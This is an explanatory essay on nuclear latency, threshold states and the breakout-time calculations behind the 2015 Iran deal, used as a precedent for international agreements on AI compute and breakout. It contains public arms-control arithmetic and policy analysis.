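# Nuclear latency and threshold states as a precedent for unequal AI breakout times

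## What nuclear latency means and why it is compared with AI

Nuclear latency is the technical ability of a state without nuclear weapons to build them. Analysts usually judge it by whether the state can enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium, since producing the explosive material is the slowest and most conspicuous part of making a bomb. Nine countries have nuclear weapons. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads work on nuclear weapons at the funder Longview Philanthropy, writes in the magazine *Asterisk* that roughly two dozen more keep some latency.

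Early forecasters expected more states to build nuclear weapons than actually did. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country physically able to make atomic weapons had yet resisted doing so. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have a military nuclear capability by the 1970s. After India set off a nuclear device in 1974, the CIA listed ten more candidates for acquiring weapons. Robichaud recounts that only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea went on to acquire them, and that South Africa dismantled its six.

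Other governments have therefore spent decades dealing with states that could build a nuclear weapon but had not. They have measured this ability, tolerated it, negotiated over it, inspected the facilities behind it and in some cases bombed those facilities. People who draft international agreements on AI now face a similar problem, because the parties could reach a forbidden capability at very different speeds.

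### Two routes to weapons material

Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, while bomb designers want about 90 percent. To raise the share, a plant turns the uranium into a gas and spins it in centrifuges. The heavier uranium-238 drifts outward, leaving the gas nearer the axis very slightly richer in uranium-235. Because each centrifuge adds so little, operators link hundreds or thousands of them in cascades, where each stage feeds the next. The physics is the same at 4 percent as at 90, so an operator who wants bomb material can feed the reactor-grade product back into the machines or change the piping between them.

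Reactor fuel is also much closer to weapons material than it looks from the percentages. In natural uranium, about 7 of every 1,000 atoms are uranium-235. To enrich those 1,000 atoms to 4 percent, a plant has to remove about 825 of the other 993. To reach 90 percent, it has to remove only about 167 more. This count ignores losses, and the effort isn't exactly proportional to the number of atoms removed, but a plant that has made reactor fuel has already done most of the separating that a bomb would need.

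The other route uses plutonium, which hardly exists in nature. It forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and it stays in the used fuel, mixed with intensely radioactive waste. A reprocessing plant chops up that fuel, dissolves it in acid and chemically separates the plutonium, which can then go into fresh reactor fuel or a weapon. Breeder reactors, which produce more plutonium than they consume, gave countries such as Japan a civilian reason to reprocess on an industrial scale, according to the physicists Gsponer and Hurni (2008), in *ITER*. *ITER* puts the plutonium inventory of each such reactor at 1,000 kg or more. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, sets a "significant quantity" of plutonium at 8 kg, roughly the amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. One breeder's inventory is therefore at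 least 125 significant quantities. For highly enriched uranium, a significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235.

Breakout time, the figure that negotiators use most, is the time a state would need to make enough weapons-grade material for one bomb once it decides to. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep that time at a year or more. Breakout time doesn't include the further work of shaping the metal, building the explosive system around it and fitting the weapon to an aircraft or missile.

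### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty permits

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has 191 parties, divided into two classes. The five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 agree not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone else. All the others agree, in Article II, not to make or acquire them. Article III requires these other states to accept safeguards, which are the declarations, measurements, cameras and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In exchange, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, as long as the state keeps to the ban on weapons. Article VI adds a commitment to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament but sets no deadline.

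None of these articles mentions enrichment or reprocessing. William Foster, who headed the US arms control agency during the negotiations, told the Senate in 1968 that neither enrichment nor stockpiling fissionable material would breach Article II if done under safeguards as part of a peaceful programme. Latency is therefore legal under the treaty, and Robichaud observes that a state can meet all its obligations and still be "a screw's turn" from assembling a weapon. Gsponer and Hurni, who are far more alarmed about latency than he is, agree that it fits the letter of the treaty. Article X also lets a party withdraw on three months' notice, which is longer than some states would need to produce enough material for a first bomb.

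Inspections narrow this gap but do not close it. Under a basic safeguards agreement, the state declares which sites and materials inspectors will see, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme under such an agreement until the 1991 Gulf War. About 140 states have since accepted the stricter Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and quicker access. The protocol makes it harder to conceal sneakout, the production of weapons material at hidden sites, but it lets states keep their centrifuges.

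Most of the pressure on latent states has come from outside the treaty's text. The United States offered its allies protection on the understanding that they would go without nuclear weapons. Exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict sales of sensitive equipment. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iraq, Iran and North Korea, and Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

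### Latency, threshold states and hedging

A threshold state could build a nuclear weapon within weeks or months of deciding to, but has not done so. The usual example is Iran in the years before Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025. Latency and threshold status both describe what a state is able to do, while hedging means deliberately keeping the option to build weapons quickly without deciding to build them.

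The idea of hedging owes much to Ariel Levite, who asked in *Never Say Never Again* (2002/03) why the dozens of nuclear-armed states that people feared in the 1960s never appeared. He gave most of the credit to the United States, for creating a political climate in which would-be proliferators held back. But he also thought that scholars, who had studied states that pursued the bomb and states that gave it up, had overlooked hedging, a strategy between the two. His broad definition includes states that only appear to keep open the option of building nuclear weapons, and it allows anything from several weeks to a few years to build them, so a hedger may be a long way from the threshold.

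In *Seeking the Bomb* (2022), Vipin Narang, a political scientist at MIT, divided hedgers further by the threats they face and the protection they have. A state that develops the technology without facing an acute threat practises technical hedging. Narang describes its attitude, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's review of the book, as "explicitly not now, but implicitly not never". His examples are Argentina and Brazil. A state that faces an acute threat but has a formal guarantee from a great power practises insurance hedging, shortening the time it would need to build a weapon in case the guarantee fails. Japan is the main case. An acutely threatened state with no such guarantee practises hard hedging if its politicians have not agreed to go for a weapon, as Narang finds in Cold War Sweden. Once they agree, the state has moved from hedging to active weaponisation. The Carnegie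 Endowment's *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (2021) also places this boundary at the domestic political decision.

A state can have latency without hedging. The Netherlands hosts a large enrichment plant at Almelo, which sells its output to power companies, and there is no good evidence that Dutch governments keep it as a route to a bomb. Analysts have often missed such cases. In *Nuclear Hedging and Latency*, Levite (2019) argued that intelligence analysts, and many scholars after them, saw an intent to build weapons where little or none existed. He wrote that even activity that looks plainly military can have other motives.

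A couple of dozen states have had the technology to build nuclear weapons, many of them for decades, and have not built them. Robichaud's explanation is that most governments weighed the benefits and drawbacks, decided against the bomb and kept to that decision. This fits the record better than the view of Gsponer and Hurni, who gave intent less weight. Writing about a proposal to build ITER, an experimental fusion reactor, in Japan, they argued that the last step from latent to actual weapons might depend less on a democratic decision than on whether the technology was available. They also saw Japan's latent capability as the result of many small, independent steps rather than a few deliberate decisions, and they are probably right about how latency accumulates. A neighbour who has to plan for the worst may still find little reassurance in past restraint, because a government can change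 its decision faster than it can change its centrifuge plants.

### Breakout time for AI

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) applies the term "breakout time" to AI, defining it as the time a country would need to develop dangerous AI capabilities, or to carry out certain AI activities, probably in violation of an agreement. For a country that is party to an agreement, this is the time between deciding to break it and reaching a forbidden capability. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development. AI has no agreed endpoint like the known quantity of fissile material used to define nuclear breakout, and Barnett and Scher ask about several different times, including how long a country would need to produce a chip in the class of Nvidia's H100,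 build a covert data centre or reach a given level of capability. They pose these as research questions and offer no figures.

The idea can be applied to two detailed proposals. The first is a draft treaty that a MIRI team published in November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which is concerned with AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform), and would have to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The ceiling is low, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Nobody could keep chips with more combined performance than 16 H100s (16 "H100-equivalents") outside monitored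 sites. The draft also restricts research, because better methods have been cutting the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model as capable as one that takes 10^24 FLOP today could be trained with less than 10^22, below the threshold for approval and monitoring, in a little over four years.

The other proposal is "Plan A", set out in *AI 2040* (July 2026) by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. It is a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China slow AI down, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. As Scott Alexander (2026) explains in *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments jointly control the supply of new chips, track down an estimated 98.5 percent of existing ones and move them into data centres that each side can audit. They then raise a shared ceiling on AI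 capability at the same rate, and developers have to disclose their research to one another. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo worries that compute would pile up in the meantime, so that a race after the deal collapsed might start with ten or a hundred times as much. Plan A therefore puts China's new data centres in Canada and America's in Mongolia, where, according to *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each side could move against the other's if the deal dissolved.

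Under either agreement, the parties would start with different capabilities, and the difference in chips is the easiest to quantify. An H100 in a well-run cluster performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At that rate, 10,000 of them would finish a forbidden training run of 10^25 FLOP in about a month, and 1,000 would need nine or ten months. The 16 chips that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored would take about five years to reach even 10^24 FLOP.

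Starting capability also affects breakout time, since a party that already has a model just below the forbidden level needs less further progress to reach it. That progress may be quick. The same summary quotes *AI 2040* as putting only two months between AI that outperforms top human experts and superintelligence on its default path.

Breakout time also depends on access to other people's methods. Barnett and Scher point out that AI developers increasingly keep their best techniques unpublished, and that security against theft is weak. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer architecture behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. With that advantage, the party with 1,000 chips could finish its nine-month run in about 40 days. Plan A would shrink this part of the gap by making everyone's research visible,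 so chips and location would account for more of what remains. MIRI's draft would try to stop the methods from improving.

MIRI's draft also contains a compromise much like Article IV of the NPT. Scher and colleagues admit that keeping AI chips could make breakout time too short for anyone to intervene. If the world destroyed its chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips, under monitoring, so that people could keep using present-day AI. The drafters of the NPT accepted a similar risk for the sake of nuclear power.

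The comparison has limits. Robichaud notes that IAEA inspectors know which activities lead towards a bomb, while AI experts had reached no consensus on which activities are unsafe. AI may also allow less room for failure. The NPT has survived India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquiring nuclear weapons, whereas Scher and colleagues hold that a single superintelligence, built by anyone anywhere, would be as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange. On that view, a nuclear arrangement that worked most of the time would be a poor model for AI. But the nuclear record is long, and it bears directly on when, and on what terms, parties that could arm at very different speeds have lived with the difference. Any AI agreement between unequal parties would have to address that question.

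## How breakout time is calculated and why the Iran deal chose one year

To find a breakout time for uranium, analysts divide the work needed to enrich one bomb's worth by the work a state's centrifuges can do in a year. Negotiators used the result to set the main limits in the 2015 nuclear deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), which Iran concluded with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Before the deal, US officials thought Iran could enrich enough uranium for a bomb in two to three months, and they wanted that to take at least a year. The calculation is simple, and most of the argument was about which numbers to use in it.

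### The work in one bomb's worth

An enrichment plant splits its feed (F kilograms of uranium) into an enriched product (P) and a depleted waste called tails (T). Nothing disappears on the way, so F = P + T, and the uranium-235 that goes in also equals the uranium-235 that comes out. If f, p and t are the fractions of uranium-235 in the feed, product and tails, these two conditions give

F/P = (p − t) / (f − t)

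Physicists measure how thoroughly a mixture has separated with a value function:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

The function is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and grows as the mixture becomes purer in either direction. The effort of enrichment, in separative work units (SWU), is the total value of what comes out minus the value of what went in:

SWU = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f)

Suppose a plant enriches natural uranium from 0.711 percent uranium-235 to 90 percent and leaves 0.4 percent in the tails. Each kilogram of product then takes about 288 kg of feed and produces 287 kg of tails. The enrichment work is 1.7578 + 287.10 × 5.4733 − 288.10 × 4.8689, or about 170.4 separative work units (SWU). Simon Henderson gives the same figure in the Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout*, using a spreadsheet by the physicist Richard Garwin.

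One significant quantity, 25 kg of uranium-235, is contained in 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent, which takes about 4,730 separative work units (SWU) to produce. Under the JCPOA, Iran could enrich uranium with 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, its oldest type. The parties credited each with 1 SWU a year "based on historic experience", according to the EU diplomatic service's *Procedure to determine the SWU attribution* (2016). At that rate, the centrifuges would need a little over 11 months to produce one significant quantity. Dissent's *The Iran Deal Explained* also gives about a year for these machines running on natural uranium.

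Breakout time depends partly on how much uranium-235 the operator is willing to waste. Leaving 0.3 percent in the tails instead of 0.4 percent means the same job takes nearly 13 months, but it uses about a quarter less natural uranium. FAS's *Calculating Output of the New Iranian Uranium Enrichment Plant* explains that an operator in a hurry would push uranium through faster and throw away more of the uranium-235.

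### Why a stock of enriched uranium shortens the time

Breakout time falls steeply if the plant can start from material it has already enriched. Garwin's spreadsheet gives the work per kilogram in the first three rows below, and the same formula gives the fourth. All four rows assume 0.4 percent tails, enough feed on hand, and cascades that can switch to the new task immediately.

| Starting material | SWU per kg of 90% product | SWU for one significant quantity | Uranium feed needed | Time with 5,060 IR-1s | Share of the work already done |
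|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural (0.711%) | 170.4 | 4,730 | 8,000 kg | 11 months | none |
| 3.67% | 63.3 | 1,760 | 760 kg | 4 months | 63% |
| 19.75% | 17.7 | 490 | 130 kg | 5 weeks | 90% |
| 60% | 4.4 | 120 | 42 kg | 9 days | 97% |

Almost all of the enrichment work goes into processing uranium that ends up as waste, called tails. In the example that starts from natural uranium, the plant strips a little uranium-235 out of each of 287 kg of tails to make 1 kg of product. Starting from 3.67 percent leaves only 26 kg of tails, and starting from 60 percent leaves half a kilogram, so the later steps handle very little material. The physicist John Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026), used a slightly purer product and leaner tails and found that 71 percent of the work is done by the time the uranium reaches 5 percent enrichment, and 97 percent by the time it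 reaches 60 percent.

The table also roughly reproduces the official estimate for Iran before the deal. *The Iran Nuclear Deal*, a guide from Harvard's Belfer Center, lists about 9,900 IR-1s enriching uranium and 7.6 tons of uranium gas enriched to no more than 3.67 percent, which was enough feed for several bombs. At 1 SWU a year per machine, Iran would have needed a little over two months to produce 1,760 SWU.

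### What each limit in the deal did

John Kerry, then US secretary of state, promised that an agreement would lengthen Iran's breakout time from "about two months" to at least a year, according to FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015). Ernest Moniz, the energy secretary, estimated the existing breakout time at two to three months and said the one-year breakout time would last at least ten years, according to JTA's *Moniz* (2015).

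The deal's text, in the EEAS's *Annex I*, first cut the number of centrifuges. Iran could enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 IR-1s, all at its Natanz plant. It could keep another 1,044 IR-1s at Fordow, its second plant, but not use them on uranium. It had to remove the rest, including about 1,000 of the more capable IR-2ms, and store them under continuous IAEA monitoring. Iran could keep testing newer models only in small numbers and without accumulating enriched uranium.

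Excluding the newer models mattered because each does several times the work of an IR-1. In *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016), the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that studies proliferation, put the IR-2m at 3.7 SWU a year in a working cascade. At that rate, adding 1,000 of them would have increased the capacity that the deal allowed by nearly three-quarters.

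The second limit was on material. Iran could enrich to no more than 3.67 percent and keep no more than 300 kg of the resulting gas, or its equivalent in other chemical forms. It had held about 10,000 kg of low-enriched uranium, and had to dilute the surplus or exchange it abroad for natural uranium. It also had to turn its remaining uranium oxide enriched to between 5 and 20 percent into research-reactor fuel, dilute it or send it out of the country. The permitted 300 kg of gas contains about 200 kg of uranium, roughly a quarter of the amount listed in the table for one bomb. Using it would save Iran about 800 SWU and cut the ideal time on 5,060 machines from 11 months to a little over nine.

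Neither limit alone would have produced a one-year breakout time. With 5,060 machines and its old stockpile, Iran would have needed about four months. With 300 kg of stock but every installed machine running, it would have needed about two. David Albright, who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, described this trade-off between machines and stockpile to the US Senate during the talks. In *Next Steps to Achieve a Comprehensive Deal*, Albright (2014) calculated that a one-year breakout would leave room for only about 2,000 IR-1s if Iran kept a large stock of low-enriched uranium, but 4,000 to 5,000 if the stock was small.

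The official figure is a year rather than nine months because real plants are slower than the formula. *Coming Up Short* (2026), a post on the blog strategicsimplicity, illustrates this with a simple model. Iran starts with 300 kg of material at 3.67 percent and 5,000 SWU of capacity, and reinstalls two cascades of IR-1s a month. It needs about 1,000 kg of the material for a bomb, because the model assumes a wasteful dash with 1.5 percent tails, and it has that much by the end of the seventh month. Enriching it to 90 percent takes just under two more months, which brings the total to nine. Rearranging the cascades brings it closer to a year, though the author admits to "some hand-waving" at that step.

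The redesign of the Arak reactor kept plutonium from becoming a quicker route to a weapon than uranium, but it did not change the uranium breakout time. Richard Nephew, a former US negotiator, estimated in Brookings' *Based on breakout timelines, the world is better off* (2015) that the original heavy-water reactor would have made one or two weapons' worth of plutonium a year. Under the deal, Iran had to fill the openings of the old reactor vessel with concrete and build a core that ran on uranium enriched to 3.67 percent. The design attached to the EEAS text would yield about 1.1 kg of plutonium, including about 850 g of plutonium-239, in a cycle of roughly 250 days. At that rate, producing a significant quantity of 8 kg would take more than seven cycles, or around five years of operation.

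Iran also agreed to send the Arak reactor's spent fuel abroad for as long as the reactor operated, and not to reprocess any spent fuel for 15 years. Nephew thought the plutonium route might take decades. Even before the deal, though, Iran had no reprocessing plant and the Arak reactor was unfinished.

### How the year would have shrunk

The limits ran from Implementation Day, 16 January 2016, and ended at different times.

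| Commitment | Length | Due to end |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 5,060 IR-1s enriching | 10 years | January 2026 |
| Limits on deploying IR-2m and IR-4 machines, under Iran's enrichment plan | 13 years | January 2029 |
| 3.67% ceiling, 300 kg cap, no enrichment at Fordow, no reprocessing | 15 years | January 2031 |
| IAEA surveillance of centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows | 20 years | January 2036 |
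| IAEA monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years | January 2041 |
| Removal of Arak's spent fuel | Life of the reactor | No date |
| Ban on listed weapon-development work | Not limited | No date |

The public text said little about years 11 to 13. Iran's own enrichment plan, which the other parties had accepted but not published, covered that period in more detail. The Associated Press obtained it in 2016, and Albright's Institute for Science and International Security then set out its contents. Iran could install 2,500 to 3,500 IR-2m or IR-4 centrifuges by the end of year 13, plus one full cascade each of two newer types. Capacity would rise from about 5,000 SWU a year to about 14,600, which contradicts the claim in the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* that limits on advanced machines would hold Iran's total capacity steady through those years. The institute cut its estimate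 of breakout time at the end of year 13 from six months to four. It calculated the new figure by dividing 12 months by three, which it acknowledged might understate the time.

The negotiators tried to tie the number of new centrifuges to their output. If the IAEA measured an IR-4 at 3.6 SWU a year or less, Iran could have 3,500 of them, and if it measured 5 or more, Iran could have 2,500. Under the EEAS procedure, the IAEA would pick a cascade at random, Iran would run natural uranium through it for nine hours and then collect the output for three, and each side would analyse half of the samples. Inspectors would repeat the test every eight months. But the plan gave Iran a reason to improve its centrifuges, because the allowance stopped falling at 5 SWU. With 6-SWU machines, Iran could have produced 15,000 SWU a year from the same 2,500 centrifuges.

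The 300 kg cap would have held back some of this growth until year 15. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* calculated that with a 300 kg stock, Iran would need about 65,000 IR-1s to break out within four weeks. Iran said it intended to build 100,000 SWU of capacity after year 13. Once it could also stockpile uranium enriched to nearly 20 percent, a plant of that size could complete the remaining 490 SWU of enrichment for one bomb in about two days. In *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)*, Albright therefore warned the Senate in 2015 that breakout could shrink to days after year 15. The United States left the deal in 2018 and Iran began exceeding its limits in 2019, so most of this schedule never took effect.

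### Why twelve months

Negotiators wanted other governments to have enough time to stop Iran after it had started a breakout. Wendy Sherman, who led the US team, said that any breakout had to be so slow and so visible that it would stand "no chance of success". Moniz wrote in *A nuclear deal that offers a safer world* (Gulf News, 2015) that a year was more than enough to respond effectively. Albright argued that if breakout is very short, the only available response is military, and that each added month makes room for diplomacy and sanctions.

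Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, divided the time into steps in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* (2015). If Iran broke the rules openly, inspectors would notice within about two weeks, and the agency's board would need another one or two to refer the matter to the UN Security Council. If Iran cheated secretly, inspectors might depend on swabs from the plant, which take at least two months to analyze. A second round of samples and an exchange with Iran would add another month. Heinonen used breakout estimates shorter than the official one, and expected this process to leave other governments three or four months to act. If breakout took a full year, the same steps would leave them about nine months.

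In *The Iran Time Bomb* (2015), Heinonen, the former CIA director Michael Hayden and the Iran scholar Ray Takeyh argued that even a year might be too short, because officials would first have to validate any sign of cheating. Emily Landau made a similar case in *12 Months Is Not Enough Time to Stop an Iranian Nuclear Breakout*, published in The National Interest, pointing to eleven years of slow dealings with Iran. Small or disputed breaches would be the hardest to handle. Albright noted that 5,000 IR-1s would produce about 100 kg of low-enriched gas a month, a third of the permitted stock, so Iran would have to get rid of material almost continually to stay under the cap. Inspectors could easily find a small overrun without anyone being sure that a breakout had begun.

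Albright's institute thought six months could be adequate under certain conditions. No calculation of the steps produces exactly twelve months. An air strike would need much less time and sanctions could need more, so the choice of a year reflected a judgement about which responses governments wanted to keep available.

### The dispute over the estimate

Some of the disagreement came from different inputs. Heinonen's estimate in March 2015 was about nine months, or seven to eight if Iran kept 500 kg of low-enriched gas. He assumed 6,500 centrifuges, the number then in press reports, and 5,000 SWU for a bomb. The final deal allowed 5,060 centrifuges, which by his arithmetic for natural uranium gives almost exactly 12 months. Estimates also depend on centrifuge performance. Heinonen put the IR-1's record at 0.75 to 1 SWU a year, and at the lower figure the 11-month example becomes 15 months.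 *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (Arms Control Association, 2020) cites a *New York Times* report that the US government ran a cascade of IR-1s to test its assumptions.

Albright's institute worked with centrifuge specialists at the University of Virginia and got a result close to the government's. For about 6,000 IR-1s and a 300 kg stock, it estimated an average breakout time of 12 to 14 months and a minimum of 11 to 12. It differed from the government over the machines in storage. Albright calculated that Iran would need six or seven months if it began a breakout by reinstalling its roughly 1,200 IR-2m centrifuges at two cascades a month, and nine or ten if it reinstalled only IR-1s.

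Alan Kuperman, a political scientist at the University of Texas, had already called the idea that Iran would leave its spare centrifuges in storage "laughable". In *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* (Brookings, 2015), Nephew agreed that Iran would use them, but said the official one-year estimate already included the time needed to install and balance them. In its two fastest years, Iran had installed about 11,000 centrifuges, fewer than the 13,000 or so it would have in reserve. Kuperman wanted Iran to destroy the spares. Nephew replied that Iran would then demand factories to replace broken centrifuges, and that legal production on that scale would make secret production harder to detect.

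Nephew's point about pace doesn't refute Albright's estimate, because Albright used a similar pace. Moniz had told the Senate that reinstalling everything would take two to three years, which works out to two or three cascades a month. The two estimates differ on whether Iran would start with the IR-2ms and whether those centrifuges would work immediately. Iran had run only one production-sized cascade of IR-2ms, in a pilot plant, and had never operated the six cascades at its main plant. Albright said the discrepancy needed further study.

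Inspectors monitored the stored centrifuges, so they would probably notice within weeks if Iran began reinstalling them. A breakout that started this way would take six or seven months. By Heinonen's timetable for open violations, other governments would have five or six months to act, well short of the nine they would have in a concealed breakout lasting a full year. This is the most serious weakness that the critics found in the official figure for the first decade.

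### Weapon-building, the perfect dash and the single bomb

Breakout time doesn't include the time needed to turn enriched gas into a weapon. Kelsey Davenport and Julia Masterson reported in a 2020 Arms Control Association analysis that former US officials estimated this work would take about a year, while according to a leaked Israeli assessment, Iran would need about two years to build a bomb. They argued that people who confuse breakout with having a weapon will see the danger as more immediate than it is, and may bomb too soon.

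Albright accepted that building a weapon after enrichment takes time, but argued for leaving that work out of breakout time because outsiders have little chance of seeing it. Enrichment needs large plants that inspectors can watch, while a government can make electronic or metal parts in ordinary-looking workshops. Davenport and Masterson agreed that Iran could hide this stage more easily. Counting only enrichment therefore makes sense for setting limits on centrifuges, but it misleads the public about how far a state is from a bomb unless the time for the later work is added.

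The calculation also assumes that nothing goes wrong. Henderson called perfect performance unlikely in a programme that foreign sabotage had "repeatedly plagued", and Nephew observed that centrifuges break when installed in a hurry. A planner might still want the worst case, so Albright's institute published both a minimum and an average, but treated the average as the better guide. The official one-year estimate was still less cautious than it sounded, because the outcome that worried Albright most depended on Iran getting good results from centrifuges the deal had put in storage.

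Many of the deal's supporters doubted that any government would break out for a single bomb. Nephew wrote that having one crude weapon would leave Iran in its most precarious position, exposed to attack with no second weapon to respond with. The Arms Control Association noted that Iran would also be relying on an untested design. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* instead uses a benchmark of five warheads, the number Iran aimed for when it began its weapons work decades ago. Producing five significant quantities from natural uranium would take about 23,700 SWU, or more than four and a half years on 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges.

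Iran would have expanded its enrichment capacity during those years, however. A state that has expelled inspectors can keep adding centrifuges, so it should produce each bomb's worth of material faster than the last. Other governments would also find it harder to intervene once they thought Iran might have one weapon. One bomb's worth is therefore a reasonable deadline for stopping Iran, even though Iran would be unlikely to stop there. By contrast, Kuperman argued that Iran might need less than 25 kg for a bomb, but Nephew thought that a state risking so much on its first weapon would want extra material as a safety margin.

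A short breakout time also does not show that a state has decided to build a weapon. Davenport and Masterson noted that Iran's fell to between three and six months in the year to June 2020, while the US State Department still judged that Iran had not decided to build one. The calculation covers only the centrifuges that inspectors can count. US intelligence thought that if Iran did try to build a bomb, it would be more likely to enrich uranium at secret sites, where outsiders would not know how many centrifuges there were or when they had started.

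## Breakout at known sites and sneakout at hidden ones

Limits on a state's declared centrifuges do not directly slow down a secret plant. If a deal lengthens the breakout time at a declared plant from two months to a year, a secret project looks more attractive by comparison, even though it is no faster than before. Negotiators therefore also had to guard against sneakout.

A secret enrichment plant does not have to be large. Iran designed Fordow for about 3,000 centrifuges, and Michael Eisenstadt of the Washington Institute (2015) estimated that it could make enough uranium for one or two bombs a year. His estimate fits the arithmetic. At one separative work unit (SWU) a year each, 3,000 IR-1 centrifuges fed with 3.67 percent enriched uranium would take about seven months per bomb, or about 19 months if they started from natural uranium. Around 800 newer IR-2ms could do the same work, and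 Eisenstadt wanted any deal to restrict centrifuge research tightly because better machines make smaller secret plants possible.

Inspectors at a declared plant know how much uranium and how many centrifuges to expect, so they look for changes, but somebody has to find a hidden plant before they can inspect it. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary therefore separates the search for missing material and unreported production at declared sites from the search for undeclared activity in the country as a whole.

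### How soon inspectors aim to notice

The IAEA has traditionally timed its routine inspections by how fast a state could turn diverted material into bomb parts. The middle column below gives the targets its 2001 glossary set for detecting an abrupt diversion. The right-hand column gives the time needed to make finished metal components, assuming the state has already built and tested everything else it needs.

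| Material | Target for detection | Time to make bomb components |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, unirradiated | 1 month | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from oxide |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 3 months | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 1 year | 3–12 months |

These targets applied to states that had no Additional Protocol or for which the IAEA had not yet concluded that nothing was undeclared. The 2022 glossary gives no fixed periods and describes targets that the agency sets for each state.

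The one-year target for low-enriched uranium is much longer than the breakout times that worried negotiators. Before the deal, estimates put Iran's breakout time from this material at two to three months. Uranium enriched to 19.75 percent has the same one-year target, though the centrifuges that the deal allowed could have enriched it to weapons grade in about five weeks. For 60 percent uranium, the target is one month, compared with a breakout time of nine days. Inspectors who kept to the standard timetable might have learned of a breakout after it had succeeded, so in Iran they had to inspect far more often.

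Inspectors have not always met even the standard targets. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2017) reports that in 2000 they fully met the timeliness goals for weapons-usable material at 85 percent of the facilities that held it. Analysts at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, also thought the IAEA's threshold for missing material was too high. In the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, they repeated their proposal to cut the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight. With the smaller quantity, the 11-month breakout from natural uranium would take about six weeks.

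### How Natanz and Fordow came to light

Routine inspections did not reveal either of Iran's two main enrichment plants. Iran had bought centrifuge technology in the 1980s and 1990s from Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan's smuggling network. In August 2002 an Iranian dissident group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. By then Iran was running one secret site in Tehran and building two at Natanz, as James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment recounted in *Who Cares about an Iranian Nuclear Breakout?* (The National Interest, 2014). The larger Natanz plant had room for 50,000 centrifuges, which Eisenstadt estimated could supply 25 to 30 bombs a year.

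In 2006 Iran resumed tunnelling into a mountain near the city of Qom, where it later prepared to install the Fordow centrifuges. Western intelligence agencies discovered the plant and were about to expose it when Iran declared it to the IAEA in September 2009. The United States, Britain and France made it public the same month. Robert Einhorn, a State Department adviser on non-proliferation until 2013, explained in *Preventing a Nuclear-Armed Iran*, a Brookings report of March 2014, that the plant looked suspicious because it was deep underground, on a site the military had used, and too small to contribute much to a nuclear power programme.

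Iran replied that it needed Fordow as a backup in case someone attacked Natanz, and that it did not have to report new plants until a later stage of construction. It had accepted Modified Code 3.1, which requires notice as soon as a state decides to build, but had then stopped applying it.

According to Eisenstadt, the United States learned of both plants several years after work on them began but several years before they could operate. Other governments would therefore have had time to respond. Because this record includes only plants that were discovered, it probably makes detection look easier than it is. The United States learned of North Korea's enrichment plant at Yongbyon only in 2010, when the North Koreans showed it to visiting former US officials. It did not learn of the reactor North Korea was building in Syria until 2007, when the work was nearly complete.

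### What the deal added against hidden plants

Enriching uranium in secret takes more than a hidden enrichment plant. According to the Arms Control Association's *How the Iran Deal Prevents a Covert Nuclear Weapons Program*, Iran would also have needed a hidden plant to convert raw uranium into a form that centrifuges can use. Einhorn added an unmonitored source of uranium ore, a centrifuge workshop and the movement of material between the sites. A cheating state can do without some of these by diverting material or parts from its declared programme, and the JCPOA tried to prevent such diversion.

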